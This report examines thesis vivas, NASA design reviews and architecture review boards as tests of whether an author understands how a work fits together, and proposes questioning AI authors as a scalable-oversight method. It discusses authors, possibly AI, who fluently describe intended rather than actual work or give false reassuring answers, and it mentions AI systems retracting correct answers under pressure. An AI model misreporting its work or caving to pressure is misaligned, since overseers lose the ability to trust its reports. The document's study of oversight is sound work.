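# Oral Defenses and Design Reviews as Tests of Whether an Author Understands the Whole Work

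## What are oral defenses and design reviews supposed to test?

In an oral defense, a doctoral candidate answers questions about a submitted thesis. In a design review, engineers present their design at agreed points in a project and answer reviewers' questions before the project moves to its next stage. Many companies that build their own software also have an architecture review board, a standing committee that examines proposed system designs and approves, amends or rejects them. In each case, people who did not do the work study it, or a description of it, and then question someone who did. Organizers have them do this aloud partly because they assume, though they seldom say so, that if the parts of a large work do not fit together, the problem should show when the person responsible has to explain how they fit.

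Universities, space agencies and software companies use different terms for oral defenses and design reviews, so this report defines four of its own. The artifact is the finished work under examination, such as a thesis, system design, codebase or plan. The author is the person, team or AI system that produced the artifact and answers questions about it, and the examiner is whoever asks the questions. A global flaw is a defect in how the parts of an artifact fit together, which a reader can miss even after going through every part on its own.

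Suppose an online shop has a program that sends each payment to the accounting program and, as a sensible precaution against lost messages, sends it again if no reply arrives within five seconds. The accounting program records every message it receives as a new payment, as its specification requires. Each program passes its own tests, but when the two run together on a slow network, some customers pay twice.

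Whether a work has a global flaw is a separate question from whether its author understands the work. An engineer may know about the double payments and keep quiet, and a student may be unable to explain a sound analysis that a supervisor designed.

### The thesis defense

The British version, the viva voce or viva, is held in private. Under the University of Sheffield's *Guidance notes for examiners of research degree examinations* (2025), a candidate normally has two examiners, one from the university's academic staff and one senior academic or practitioner from outside, who usually leads the questioning. The supervisor attends only in exceptional cases, at the candidate's request. Each examiner first reads the thesis and writes an independent report, which may list points to explore but may not recommend a result. The examiners compare these reports shortly before the viva. Examiners at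 the University of Melbourne in Australia also assess the thesis first, and their questions then mainly address concerns they have already identified, according to the university's *Understanding the viva examination*.

To test whether the chapters fit together, an examiner might point out that chapter 2 defines poverty by income while the survey in chapter 5 counts what a household owns, and ask how the survey answers the thesis's question.

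Sheffield's examiners then agree on a recommendation, which the faculty must approve. They can pass the thesis as it stands, allow three months for minor corrections or six for major ones, or give the candidate a year to revise and resubmit. They can also recommend a lower degree or an outright fail. If they are happy with the thesis but less happy with the candidate's performance, they can call a second oral examination and leave the thesis unchanged. This last option makes sense only if the viva tests something besides the thesis.

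It is less clear whether the viva tests how well the parts fit together. Sheffield requires "a coherent body of work", but explains the phrase mostly by listing contents: a summary, an introduction, the aims, a discussion of the findings, the conclusions and the wider context. Examiners judge coherence in the thesis section of their report. In the viva section, they comment on the candidate's knowledge of the field and ability to defend the work. None of the university's four stated purposes for the viva mentions coherence, although one, clarifying issues that the examiners have found, could include it. Candidates who submit a set of papers instead of one long text address coherence more directly, because they must write a commentary that links the papers and explains how they fit together.

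Elsewhere the defense is often public. *The public defence of a doctoral thesis* (2025) sets out the rules at Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university. An outside critic, called the opponent, leads the questioning in front of an audience, and then an examination board, normally of three, asks its own questions. Most theses there are made up of papers, which the board has already reviewed, and the opponent and the board receive the printed thesis at least three weeks ahead. The audience may ask questions too, and the chairperson cannot close the event until the candidate has dealt with everyone's questions. The board then decides by majority vote whether to pass or fail.

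Less depends on the defense itself at Dutch universities. Radboud University's *Doctorate regulations* define a thesis as a manuscript that the manuscript committee has already approved. At Leiden University, questioning ends after 45 minutes, and the university's *PhD ceremony* rules allow each committee member one question unless the rector permits a second. An examiner with one question can hardly pursue a doubtful answer. *Doctoral defence formats*, a comparison of 26 countries, 24 of which hold an oral defense, argues that a defense's role depends on when it takes place. A defense held before the university accepts the thesis works as an examination, while one held afterwards works more as a ceremony. Belgium has both, a closed session first and a public one later.

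### The engineering design review

A spacecraft project passes through a series of reviews, two of which deal most directly with the design. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for systems engineering, lists what the technical team must have ready for each. The preliminary design review requires a preliminary design, a plan for integrating the parts, and a plan for checking that the system meets its requirements and serves its intended use. The critical design review requires the detailed design. NASA holds each review when the documents are mature enough, rather than on a fixed date. The team brings nearly final drafts, revises them in line with the comments it accepts, and can then change them only with formal approval.

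A separate document, the integration plan, thus covers how the parts fit together. It is due early because a mismatch between two parts costs more to repair after they are made. In PPI's *NASA Project Process Flow Wall Chart*, a summary of the agency's process in an engineering training company's library, the team begins building hardware for qualification tests once the preliminary review is over.

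NASA convenes a standing review board for its larger projects. According to NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), members come from outside the project's chain of management and must have no conflicts of interest or an approved plan for handling them. The core members stay the same between reviews, so by the critical design review they know the project's history and past arguments. The board judges the project's contribution to the agency's goals, management, technical approach, cost and schedule, other resources, and handling of risk, so much of its attention goes to matters other than the design.

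A design reviewer might point out that the power budget assumes the heater and the main radio never run at the same time, and ask whether the operations plan ever has them running together. The power engineer and the operations planner may give different answers even if each has done careful work. NASA described the aim of such reviews in its *Independent Life Cycle Review Process FAQs* (2007), which says that review lets the development team, as well as the independent reviewers, "see how well the work holds together" and examine the assumptions behind the project's claim to be ready.

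The board only advises, and a senior official whom NASA calls the Decision Authority approves the move to the next phase. The discrepancies and requests for action that reviewers submit in writing need an agreed response, and the official signs a memorandum to close the review. Some problems may remain at that point if there is a timely plan for dealing with them. A team may therefore get permission to proceed along with a list of things to fix, much as a doctoral candidate may pass with corrections.

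### The architecture review board

Architecture review boards have no common rulebook, and practice varies widely between companies. Members are typically senior engineers from several departments, along with people responsible for security and operations. The team proposing a system sends them a design document, often a short one with diagrams, a few days before presenting it at a meeting.

Much of the questioning in a design review is about how the proposed system fits its surroundings: which existing systems it depends on, who will repair it at night, and whether the company already owns something that does the same job. For example, if the design keeps all customer records in Ireland, but the reporting service the team plans to reuse copies whatever it reads to a data center in Virginia, a reviewer might ask which of the two will change. Some organizations use a set procedure for these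 questions, such as the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which works through concrete scenarios.

The board can approve the design, attach conditions, send it back or turn it down, and in many companies a team cannot go ahead without its consent. That gives it more direct power than NASA's board has. But it usually has less evidence to judge from, because the code often does not exist yet, and where it does, the members are unlikely to have read it. They examine the author's description of the artifact, which can be coherent even when the artifact is not.

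### Several purposes in one event

Oral defenses and design reviews serve several purposes, and the people who run them do not always agree on which matters most. The two easiest to confuse are judging the work and judging the author, because the same question can serve both. Örebro University in Sweden tries to separate them. The opponent's task is to review the research, "not to examine or test the author's knowledge", and a separate committee votes on the written thesis and its defense. At Sheffield, the viva is meant to establish, among other things, that the candidate's knowledge is of doctoral standard. In *Examining the doctoral viva*, Poole (2015) found among 27 academics that British examiners differ over the viva's purpose. One described it as an examination of the links between the thesis and the candidate.

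Confirming authorship is a narrower purpose. Sheffield and Melbourne both list it among the purposes of the viva. Australian examiners have traditionally judged the thesis on paper alone, but Melbourne has made the viva compulsory for doctoral candidates who start from 2025. Its candidates must leave phones and smart watches in another room, show on camera what they have brought with them, and answer any pending question before they take a break. These precautions help ensure that the answers are the candidate's own, but they don't test whether the thesis is consistent, and a candidate can write every word of a thesis whose chapters contradict each other. Engineering review boards have little need to confirm authorship, because spacecraft are designed by teams.

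All of these defenses and reviews also give the author advice. NASA expects its technical reviews to recommend improvements as well as find weaknesses, and thesis examiners return most of their criticism as corrections to make. One of Poole's interviewees said that with a brilliant thesis he basically just wants to establish that the candidate wrote it. After that the examination is more or less over, and the conversation becomes a deep discussion that almost always gets to publishing.

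A doctoral defense can also be a ceremony. At Leiden, the committee enters in procession, and two attendants called paranymphs accompany the candidate. *Doctoral defence formats* describes the defense as, among other things, a rite of passage in which experienced researchers welcome a new member. A NASA review also marks a transition, but for a project rather than a person.

Because of this mixture, pass and fail counts alone are hard to interpret as evidence. A pass may mean that the examiners looked hard for a global flaw and found none, or that they were satisfied about authorship and spent the time on publication plans. A candidate who performs poorly may have to sit a second viva even when nothing is wrong with the thesis.

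### Why question an AI author?

Oral defenses and design reviews may have a new use because AI systems now write codebases, reports and plans that no overseer reads in full. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods of judging AI work that is too large or too difficult to check directly. Questioning the author is a natural method to try because the AI system that produced the work is usually available to answer as many times as the examiner likes. The examiner could be another AI model.

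Oral defenses and design reviews appeal mostly because they can save reviewers time. Reading time grows in proportion to length, but the time needed to check how the parts fit together can grow much faster. A work with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might conflict, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950, not counting flaws that involve three or more parts. In a real design, most pairs of parts don't affect each other, and an author who understands the work should know which ones do. Asking the author twenty well-chosen questions might therefore reveal flaws that would otherwise take weeks of reading to find.

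Oral defenses and design reviews are only a partial precedent for questioning an AI instead of reading its work. Sheffield's examiners have recently read the thesis when the viva begins and can check answers against it. NASA's reviewers have the design documents and sit on a board that stays with the project for years. The AI's overseer would have only its answers and any pages those answers gave reason to open. The architecture review board is the closest parallel, since it also works largely from the author's own account.

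## How can questioning an author reveal that the parts do not fit?

To find a global flaw, an examiner has to find where two parts clash, even though each looks fine on its own. Questioning can do this in four steps. The examiner first asks something that nobody could answer from one part alone. In answering, the author commits to a claim about how the work behaves. The examiner then draws a consequence from that claim in a follow-up question, and finally checks the artifact to see whether the consequence holds.

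### Tracing one slow payment

A variant of the online shop's double payments, with more exact timing, illustrates these steps. A payment service sends charges to a ledger and retries if it gets no reply within 10 seconds. The ledger usually commits a charge (makes the entry permanent) in under a second, but on a busy day it sometimes takes 12 seconds. Both programs meet their specifications, which require the payment service to retry after 10 seconds and allow the ledger up to 15 seconds to commit.

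An examiner who asks about one program at a time can get correct answers for an hour without getting any closer to the problem. If the examiner asks how long the payment service waits, the author can truthfully say ten seconds. If the examiner asks whether the ledger ever loses a charge, the author can truthfully say no, because it commits every valid charge it receives, even when it is busy.

The examiner asks the author to describe, second by second, what each program does with a single €40 charge when the ledger takes 12 seconds. The author replies that the payment service times out at 10 seconds and retries, and the second attempt succeeds. The author has assumed, without saying so, that the first attempt had no effect. So the examiner asks what the ledger is doing with the first request. Nothing in the design cancels that request. If the second request meets no delay, the ledger commits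 it at 11 seconds and the original at 12, and the customer has paid €80. The payment service has logged one failure and one success, so its records look normal.

The author may reply that the ledger refuses duplicates. Many payment systems do attach an identifier to each charge so that the receiving program can recognize a repeat. But the reply shows only what the author believes about the system, which may be wrong, so the examiner has to check the code. The examiner needs to find out whether the ledger compares identifiers and whether the payment service puts the same identifier on the retry. If the service creates a new one for every attempt, the ledger's check works as specified but doesn't catch the repeats.

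The check takes a few minutes, less time than a full reading, because the answers have narrowed the search to two places in the code.

Any of the steps can fail. The examiner may never think of slow replies. Following one item across a boundary, such as a charge, a kilogram of mass or a defined term, is a reasonable way to look for a clash without knowing where it is, but someone still has to choose the item and the circumstance to test. The author may say only that "the retry logic handles it", which is too vague to follow up. Or the author may notice the problem and invent a repair on the spot, so that the examiner accepts a system that hasn't been built. Preparing such questions may also force reviewers to study the design, which is useful whatever the author answers.

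### Sound and flawed work, with and without understanding

What the examiner hears depends both on the artifact and on whether the author understands how its parts work together, which gives four cases.

| | Author understands the whole | Author does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound artifact** | Answers agree with one another and with the artifact | Author may stumble, though the work is fine |
| **Flawed artifact** | A candid author traces the flaw in the open | Author may stumble, or may fluently describe the intended work instead of the actual one |

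Questioning works best at revealing a flaw when the author understands the work. An engineer who knows both programs well, but has never thought about the twelfth second, will probably notice the double charge before the examiner asks the follow-up. The author's own understanding exposes the flaw, so the purpose is not to catch people out. But the author must also be candid. If the same engineer is determined to ship on Friday, they know which false answer will sound right. They can claim that the ledger rejects duplicates, which fits everything else the examiner has heard and conflicts only with the code.

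If an author doesn't understand a sound piece of work, questioning can wrongly suggest that the work is flawed, while correctly showing that the author doesn't understand it. A viva panel has good reason to care about the author's understanding, since the degree goes to the candidate. A bank deciding whether to switch on the payment service has less reason to care, at least until something breaks and the author has to repair it.

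Questioning is hardest to interpret when the work is flawed and its author does not understand it. The author may get lost halfway through the trace, and the examiner will then look in the right place. But an author who has learned the system from its design document can recite the document, and the answer will be coherent if the document is. The examiner then has no reason to open the code, even when it charges a customer twice.

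### What an answer is worth

Some invented numbers show how much an examiner should change their mind after hearing an answer. Say that an author stumbles when the answer breaks off, contradicts an earlier one, or arrives at a result that the work should not produce. Suppose 20% of works have a global flaw, and that ordinary authors stumble 60% of the time when questioned about flawed work and 15% of the time when questioned about sound work. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a flaw after a stumble:

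P(flaw | stumble) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

After a clean answer, the same rule gives 0.08 / 0.76, or about 11%. Suppose also that some authors are fluent and stumble only 10% of the time on flawed work and 5% on sound work. The table shows the expected counts for 100 works by each kind of author.

| Invented example | Flawed works (20) | Sound works (80) | Chance of a flaw |
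|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary author stumbles | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Ordinary author answers cleanly | 8 | 68 | about 11% |
| Fluent author stumbles | 2 | 4 | about 33% |
| Fluent author answers cleanly | 18 | 76 | about 19% |

A clean answer from a fluent author is almost no evidence that the work is sound. It lowers the examiner's estimate of the probability that the work is flawed only from 20% to 19%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often authors give a clean answer when the work is flawed, divided by how often they give one when it is sound. This ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, for ordinary authors and 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, for fluent ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer carries no information.

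Asking the fluent author more questions is of limited help. If the answers were independent, an examiner would need about 14 clean answers from this author to learn as much as from one clean answer by an ordinary author. The examiner would probably need more than that, because the answers are unlikely to be independent. An author who has talked smoothly past a flaw once will tend to do it again.

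A stumble is mostly useful as a reason to read the work closely. With ordinary authors, an examiner who reads closely only after a stumble reads 24 works in 100 and has the chance to find 12 of the 20 flaws. With fluent authors, the same examiner reads six works, two of them flawed, and passes 18 flawed works without a close reading. The value of this approach therefore depends on the stumbling rates, which nobody knows for theses or software designs. Psychologists have, however, tested several of the assumptions that make a difference in rates plausible.

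### Does explaining expose what people do not know?

One assumption is that people who don't understand how something works will struggle to explain it. The best-known evidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation whose steps had to form a causal chain. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

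People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something worked. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Later work has found the same overestimate in experts as well as novices, which matters here because authors are usually experts on their own subject.

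Asking for a causal chain is much like asking an author to trace one slow payment. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests why such a request might work where a vaguer one would not. People confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, and "How does this work?" invites either kind of answer. An author asked how the ledger works may say what it is for, but to say what it does at 10, 11 and 12 seconds, the author has to know how the parts interact or notice that they don't know.

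But these experiments measured what people thought of their own understanding. The things they explained, such as zippers, had no faults, so the experiments did not test whether a listener could find one. Researchers also disagree about why the ratings fall. The usual account, which Mills and Keil (2004) share in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, is that explaining shows people the particular gaps in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six devices, including the five they had not explained.

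That first experiment had no comparison group, and people often give lower ratings the second time they use a scale, whatever happens in between. The next two experiments added a group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues report that in all three experiments, explaining one phenomenon lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others. For example, trying to explain a zipper left people less sure that they knew how snow forms. If authors react in the same way, an engineer shaken by the slow payment may also start to doubt the refund program without reason. An examiner should therefore focus on where the explanation fails and give little weight to how confident the author feels afterwards.

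### Questions the author did not expect

An author's prepared answer may come from rehearsal rather than an understanding of the work. A question the author could not have prepared for should distinguish the two. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this with pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together in a restaurant or were pretending they had. All the pairs had time to prepare, and *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* notes that this included working out which questions were likely.

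The interviewer then saw each person alone. The interviewer began with ordinary questions that the liars could expect, then asked about space and time, such as who arrived first and who sat closest to the door, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant. The lying pairs' answers matched less well than the truthful pairs' answers, but only on the questions they had not expected. According to the paper's abstract, up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers could be classified correctly by how well those answers matched, and the drawings were the most useful. Guessing would classify half of them correctly if the two groups were the same size.

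*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* offers the explanation that truthful people can remember the answer, while liars have to make one up on the spot. Two liars who invent their answers separately will invent different ones. The nearest equivalent in a design review is to ask two team members the same question in separate rooms. If the person who wrote the payment service says the ledger drops abandoned requests, and the person who wrote the ledger says it completes them, the examiner has found the double charge without reading any code.

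However, two honest diners agree because they are describing one event, which cannot contradict itself the way a design can. When two honest engineers disagree, one of them may be wrong about a sound design, or each may be right about their own half of an incoherent one. More worryingly, two engineers who share a mistaken picture of the system will agree with each other. The restaurant experiment supports the idea that surprise questions expose a missing or invented memory, which is a gap in the person. To show that the work itself is flawed, reviewers still have to examine it.

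Later studies give some support for asking about process. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes an experiment by Sooniste and colleagues in which some participants planned a mock crime and prepared a cover story, while others planned something innocent. The two groups gave similar amounts of detail when asked what they intended to do, but the truthful group gave significantly more when asked how they had planned it. *Interview Tactics*, a guide from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), cites a similar finding, that liars give more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes and less about process.

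For the payment service, the examiner could therefore ask how the author arrived at 10 seconds. An author who measured the ledger's response times will remember doing so, and would probably have come across the 12-second delays. If the author copied the figure from an older project, they will have no measurements to describe, and the examiner will learn that nobody has checked the figure against this ledger. Asking for the answer in a different form may also help. *Drawing on Liars Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (Leins, 2012) describes evidence that liars are less consistent than truth-tellers when they give one account in words and another as a picture. The examiner could ask an author who has just described the retry to sketch the messages on a whiteboard.

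An examiner may still not notice the difference just by listening. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, had adults watch interviews in which children answered either expected or unexpected questions. The children's willingness to answer the unexpected questions was a clue to whether they were lying, yet adults who watched those interviews were no better at spotting lies than adults who watched the others. The successes with pairs came from comparing their answers, so an examiner would do better to write the answers down and compare them than to trust an impression. Authors can also counter this method by learning which surprise questions a review board likes to ask and rehearsing their answers.

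### Wigmore's praise of cross-examination

Cross-examination is questioning that seeks contradictions among an author's answers, or between the answers and the artifact. In court, the opposing lawyer cross-examines a witness. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called the practice "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The law professor Jules Epstein, who quotes the line, observes that judges at all levels still treat cross-examination as sufficient for testing many kinds of evidence. This praise rests on a belief that cross-examination poses no problem for a truthful witness. For the calculation above, that belief implies that untruthful witnesses should falter far more often than truthful ones.

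Psychologists have tested that belief mostly on children. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) report in *Disorder in the courtroom?* that, in court transcripts of sexual abuse cases, 75% of the child witnesses changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Transcripts can't show whether the changes were corrections, so Zajac and Hayne (2003) staged an event whose details they knew. They took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station, and six weeks later asked them to recall it freely and then answer four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that interview, each child watched a video of it, and then a second interviewer tried to talk the child out of all four answers, right or wrong.

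For each answer, the interviewer confirmed what the child had said, asked leading or confusing questions, and then gave a reason for not believing the answer. In one script, the interviewer told the child that they probably hadn't tried on handcuffs and that somebody had just told them to say so. Of the children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all of them. They abandoned correct answers as readily as they corrected mistakes, and their final accuracy was no different from the 50% expected from guessing. This was true even of children whose first accounts had been entirely accurate.

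When people drop right and wrong answers at the same rate, a retraction doesn't help show whether the answer was wrong. Children of 9 and 10 did better in a 2006 study by Zajac and Hayne. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers. Even if they had changed every wrong answer, they would have changed wrong answers only about 2.3 times (1 / 0.43) as often as right ones. If an answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, a retraction would then raise that chance to 37% at most.

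In a later experiment by O'Neill and Zajac, some children heard the original questions again instead of being cross-examined. Their accuracy fell too, but the cross-examined children's accuracy fell several times as much, so delay and repetition don't fully explain the result.

Some evidence does favor Wigmore. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested his claim with 149 children, some of whom an adult had coached to report a misdeed they hadn't seen or deny one they had. Most of the coached children went along with the coaching in the first interview. Cross-examination then led more of them to tell the truth than repeating the original questions did. But it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations, and it made children less accurate about neutral events. A small study with experienced trial lawyers found that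 many children who had formed false beliefs became accurate under cross-examination, although with only 12 children the improvement was not statistically significant.

It would be wrong to apply the 85% figure for six-year-olds to doctoral candidates or engineers. Zajac and colleagues' review has only limited evidence on adults. Turtle and Wells (1988) showed a film of a simulated abduction to adults and to children aged 8 and 12, then asked them ten direct and ten cross-examination questions the next day. All three age groups were less accurate on the cross-examination questions. The researchers did not report how the questions were worded, so it is hard to know how closely they resembled those asked in a courtroom, let alone in a viva.

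The difference in purpose probably matters more than the difference in age. A cross-examining lawyer wants to control what the witness says, and textbooks for lawyers warn against open questions because the witness might volunteer something damaging to the lawyer's case. An examiner looking for a global flaw wants the author to volunteer damaging information. Open questions also tend to produce the most accurate answers from children. Convoluted questions make answers less accurate, and people may not notice that they have misunderstood. In one study that used lawyers' phrasing, children and adolescents who believed they had understood a question had actually understood it only 54% of the time. A reviewer who packs three conditions and a double negative into one question may get a contradictory answer only because the question was confusing.

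A reviewer can ask about the slow payment in either style. "Take one charge and tell me what each program does with it" requires the author to trace the charge. "You never really thought about timeouts, did you?" pressures the author to concede, and a concession reveals nothing about the ledger, whether it comes from a nervous student or from one of the AI systems that retract correct answers under pressure. A retraction needs checking against the artifact as much as a confident claim does. Where that is slow, someone else can ask the original question again later. When a new interviewer did this with the children one week after their cross-examination, most of them returned to their earlier answers, and their accuracy recovered.

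## What do thesis defenses catch?

Thesis examiners have usually just read the work, so they have already formed an opinion before the defense. British examiners say the viva seldom changes their minds about whether a candidate should pass, though it can change how much the candidate has to correct. Most of what they describe learning from it is about the candidate's understanding. There is much less evidence that they discover flaws in the work as a whole that they had missed when reading it.

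### How often the viva changes the verdict

One researcher followed ten British PhD examinations, observing vivas and interviewing 43 people, mainly examiners, candidates and supervisors. Examiners reached their verdict in three stages, much as at Sheffield. They read the thesis separately, compared views, and then held the viva. Most examiners said they usually agreed broadly with their co-examiner, and many had a fair idea of the result before they met the candidate. Fifteen examiners said they already had a rough category in mind on a first reading, such as exceptional, good enough to pass without major corrections, or borderline.

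Eleven of the interviewees estimated how much the thesis and the viva each count. They gave the thesis between 70% and 95% of the weight, averaging 79.5%, which leaves about a fifth for the viva. These are rough guesses by a few people about their own reasoning.

A viva that carries a fifth of the weight matters a lot for borderline theses and hardly at all for others. Suppose examiners marked both parts out of 100, counted the thesis for 80%, and set the pass mark at 50. A thesis marked 75 would pass even if the candidate scored zero in the viva, because 0.8 × 75 = 60. A thesis marked 48 would need at least 58 in the viva. British examiners don't add up marks like this, but their accounts follow the same pattern. One could not think of a case in which a viva had changed anything basic, and another said that no viva could salvage a terrible thesis. But when a thesis was doubtful, one examiner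 reported waiting until about three-quarters of the way through the viva to decide.

The questioning changed examiners' judgments in at least two of the ten examinations. In one, an examiner who had expected a few small changes decided afterward that the thesis needed major corrections. In another, the examiners had doubts about a weak thesis, but the candidate's answers gradually persuaded them to recommend a pass with major corrections. The researcher had used whatever cases were available and thought they were unlikely to include difficult vivas, so examiners may change their minds more often elsewhere.

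Defenses sometimes completely reverse the result examiners expected. An experienced examiner told Poole about a student who passed after both examiners had expected a fail, and about others who failed after the examiners had expected a pass. Another examiner had seen people salvage their PhDs by answering well. But the academics who spoke to Poole all worked in education departments, and their recollections don't show how often this happens.

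Powell and Green, introducing a collection of papers on doctoral examining, describe Vernon Trafford's observations from vivas he attended as a chair, supervisor or examiner. In his account of the period before the viva, when the examiners were talking to each other, he recorded them changing their opinion of the thesis in only 8% of instances. This suggests that a colleague rarely changes an examiner's mind, but it doesn't measure how often a candidate does.

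### What comes out in the room

In the examination that ended in major corrections, the examiners could see from the thesis that the statistical analysis was inadequate, but they couldn't tell why. In the viva it became clear that the candidate did not know enough statistics. Learning this affected what they asked for, presumably because someone who misunderstands a method can't repair an analysis just by hearing that it is wrong.

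An examiner in the same study recalled another case, in which the examiners suspected that somebody else had done the candidate's statistics. When questioned, the candidate admitted this and also admitted not understanding the results. That was a good reason to doubt the candidate, though the analysis may have been correct.

The weak thesis that passed came closer to having a global flaw. It contained some good data but no general introduction or discussion, so nothing explained how the results fitted into the field. Again, the external examiner had noticed this while reading. The viva helped to establish that the candidate understood the research and had done it largely in isolation, with little support. This kept the examiners from taking the badly assembled thesis as proof that the candidate did not understand the work, and they gave the candidate six months to revise it.

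Another examiner described using the viva similarly. If a thesis never returns to the big questions in its introduction, the examiner asks the candidate to make the connection aloud. A candidate who can do so has mainly left something out of the text, but if the candidate doesn't understand the connection, the examiner leans toward major corrections.

In all of these cases, the examiners already suspected something before the viva. Examiners also tend to judge a thesis's coherence from the written text. One internal examiner decided on the first or second reading whether a thesis was coherent. In one of the observed vivas, the examiners criticized the structure and coherence of the thesis, and the candidate did not openly agree. Later, while discussing a possible book, the candidate acknowledged that some parts added little to the argument. The candidate was conceding a problem that the examiners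 had already raised, not revealing a new one.

The viva may matter more when the work doesn't explain how its own parts fit together. One of the ten candidates submitted published creative work with a written commentary. The external examiner said that the examiners were judging the relationship between the two, which made the viva more crucial than it would be for an ordinary thesis. The examiners asked the candidate to rewrite the introduction and add to the literature review. This is one examiner's opinion about one candidate, but it suggests that researchers might look at submissions of this kind for global flaws that emerge during the viva.

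To show that a viva exposed a flaw, a researcher would need to find the flaw in the joint report the examiners wrote afterwards and in neither of the reports they wrote beforehand. None of the studies described here made that comparison, though it should be possible because many universities collect both sets of reports. Without it, an examiner's memory of finding a flaw in a viva is hard to interpret, because the question that exposed the flaw may have come from a note the examiner made while reading the thesis.

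### Doubt comes before the hard questions

Examiners tend to plan the viva around what they already think of the thesis. In *A Guide for Internal & External Doctoral Examiners*, Jackson and Tinkler (2007) advise them to decide the purpose of each viva in advance, based mainly on their assessment of the thesis. If the thesis is good, examiners often use the viva to confirm authorship, clarify a few points and discuss future work. If it is borderline, they give the candidate a chance to defend it. In the rare case that it fails, they use the viva to confirm the failure and explore why it happened. The guide draws on six years of research, including surveys and interviews, so it reflects practice as well as advice.

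Trafford's observations fit this. According to Powell and Green, he found that examiners who liked a thesis asked more discursive questions, while those who doubted it asked more precise, technical ones and probed for deeper understanding. Less experienced examiners were more likely to probe whatever they thought of the work.

Examiners ask the gentlest questions about theses they think are good. This is a sensible way to spend two hours, but it makes the viva a poor way to catch global flaws, because a thesis that contains one may still strike both examiners as good. One of Poole's interviewees described an extreme case, in which an external examiner thanked a candidate for an interesting thesis, pointed out a missing comma on page 45, and told her she had passed. That exchange would not have revealed a contradiction between two of her chapters.

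In interviews that Powell and Green summarize, the main complaint from candidates was that the viva had not examined their work as thoroughly as they wanted.

How examiners organize their questions probably matters too. Some go through the thesis page by page, which can work in mathematics, where the examiner may need to follow every step of a solution. But Jackson and Tinkler warn that the candidate may be tired by the time the discussion reaches the conclusions. A professor of urban planning told them about another approach, picking up a line of reasoning and following it throughout the thesis. This is similar to tracing a single payment through two programs, and it makes the discussion cross chapter boundaries.

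Defenses also catch less when the examiner has forgotten the details of the thesis. A professor of government told Jackson and Tinkler about reading each thesis a day or so before the viva, to be able to interrupt an answer that conflicted with something on page 47. The professor said the details were gone after a week. An examiner who read the thesis a month ago and has only skimmed the notes since can still judge whether an answer sounds reasonable, but is less likely to notice that it contradicts the text.

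### What a 96% pass rate means

Most people who reach a viva pass. DiscoverPhDs' *PhD Failure Rate* reports that 25,063 of the 26,076 candidates who sat a viva at 14 British universities between 2006 and 2017 passed, or just over 96%. The site, which advises doctoral students, obtained the universities' own records through freedom-of-information requests, but its compilation is not an official statistic.

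Only some of the universities reported what kind of pass each candidate received. At those universities, about 5% of successful candidates had no amendments to make, 79% had minor amendments and 16% had major ones. If the same proportions hold at the other universities, then of every 100 candidates who have a viva, about five pass without changes, 76 pass with minor changes, 15 pass with major changes and four fail. Nearly all of the candidates who failed received an MPhil, a lower research degree.

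Those corrections come from the whole examination, not the viva alone, and examiners could have written many of them down before the candidate arrived. In the study of ten vivas, some examiners handed over a copy of the thesis that they had already marked up.

The low failure rate is just as hard to interpret, because supervisors remove many problems first. According to DiscoverPhDs, a submitted thesis is likely to be the third or fourth version, the supervisor will have criticized each earlier one, and many universities require the supervisor's signed approval. The site also estimates that 16.2% of students leave before the viva, compared with 3.3% who fail it. Some who leave would have written weak theses, but others leave because of illness, family difficulties or a wish to do something else, so the 16.2% doesn't consist only of weak candidates filtered out early. The estimate also combines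 viva results with separate national completion figures.

The pass rate is a poor measure of how well examiners catch flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 draft theses have a global flaw serious enough to fail them. If supervisors get 16 of these repaired and the examiners catch the other four, 96% of candidates pass. If supervisors notice none of the flaws and the examiners catch only four of the 20, the pass rate is still 96%, even though the examiners have missed 16 flawed theses.

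A viva might also improve a thesis before it takes place. A candidate who expects to explain how the survey in chapter 5 answers the question in chapter 2 has a reason to check that it does. Supervisors who arrange practice vivas may add to this effect. The effect seems plausible, but the studies described here did not measure it. Researchers could do so by comparing similar theses by candidates who expected a viva and candidates who did not.

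### Australia's experience without a viva

Australia is the obvious place to look for that comparison because it has traditionally examined theses on paper alone. Poole's interviewees attributed this to distance and to an academic community that was once too small and close-knit for examiners to be detached enough. One interviewee wanted Australia to adopt vivas, and another, who had examined an Australian thesis, thought the procedure inferior.

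An examiner in the study of ten vivas drew a different lesson, observing that the Australian system "hasn't fallen apart" without them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an undetected flaw in a thesis may have no visible consequences for years, if ever. Finding out whether Australian examiners miss more flaws would require re-examining a sample of theses from both countries.

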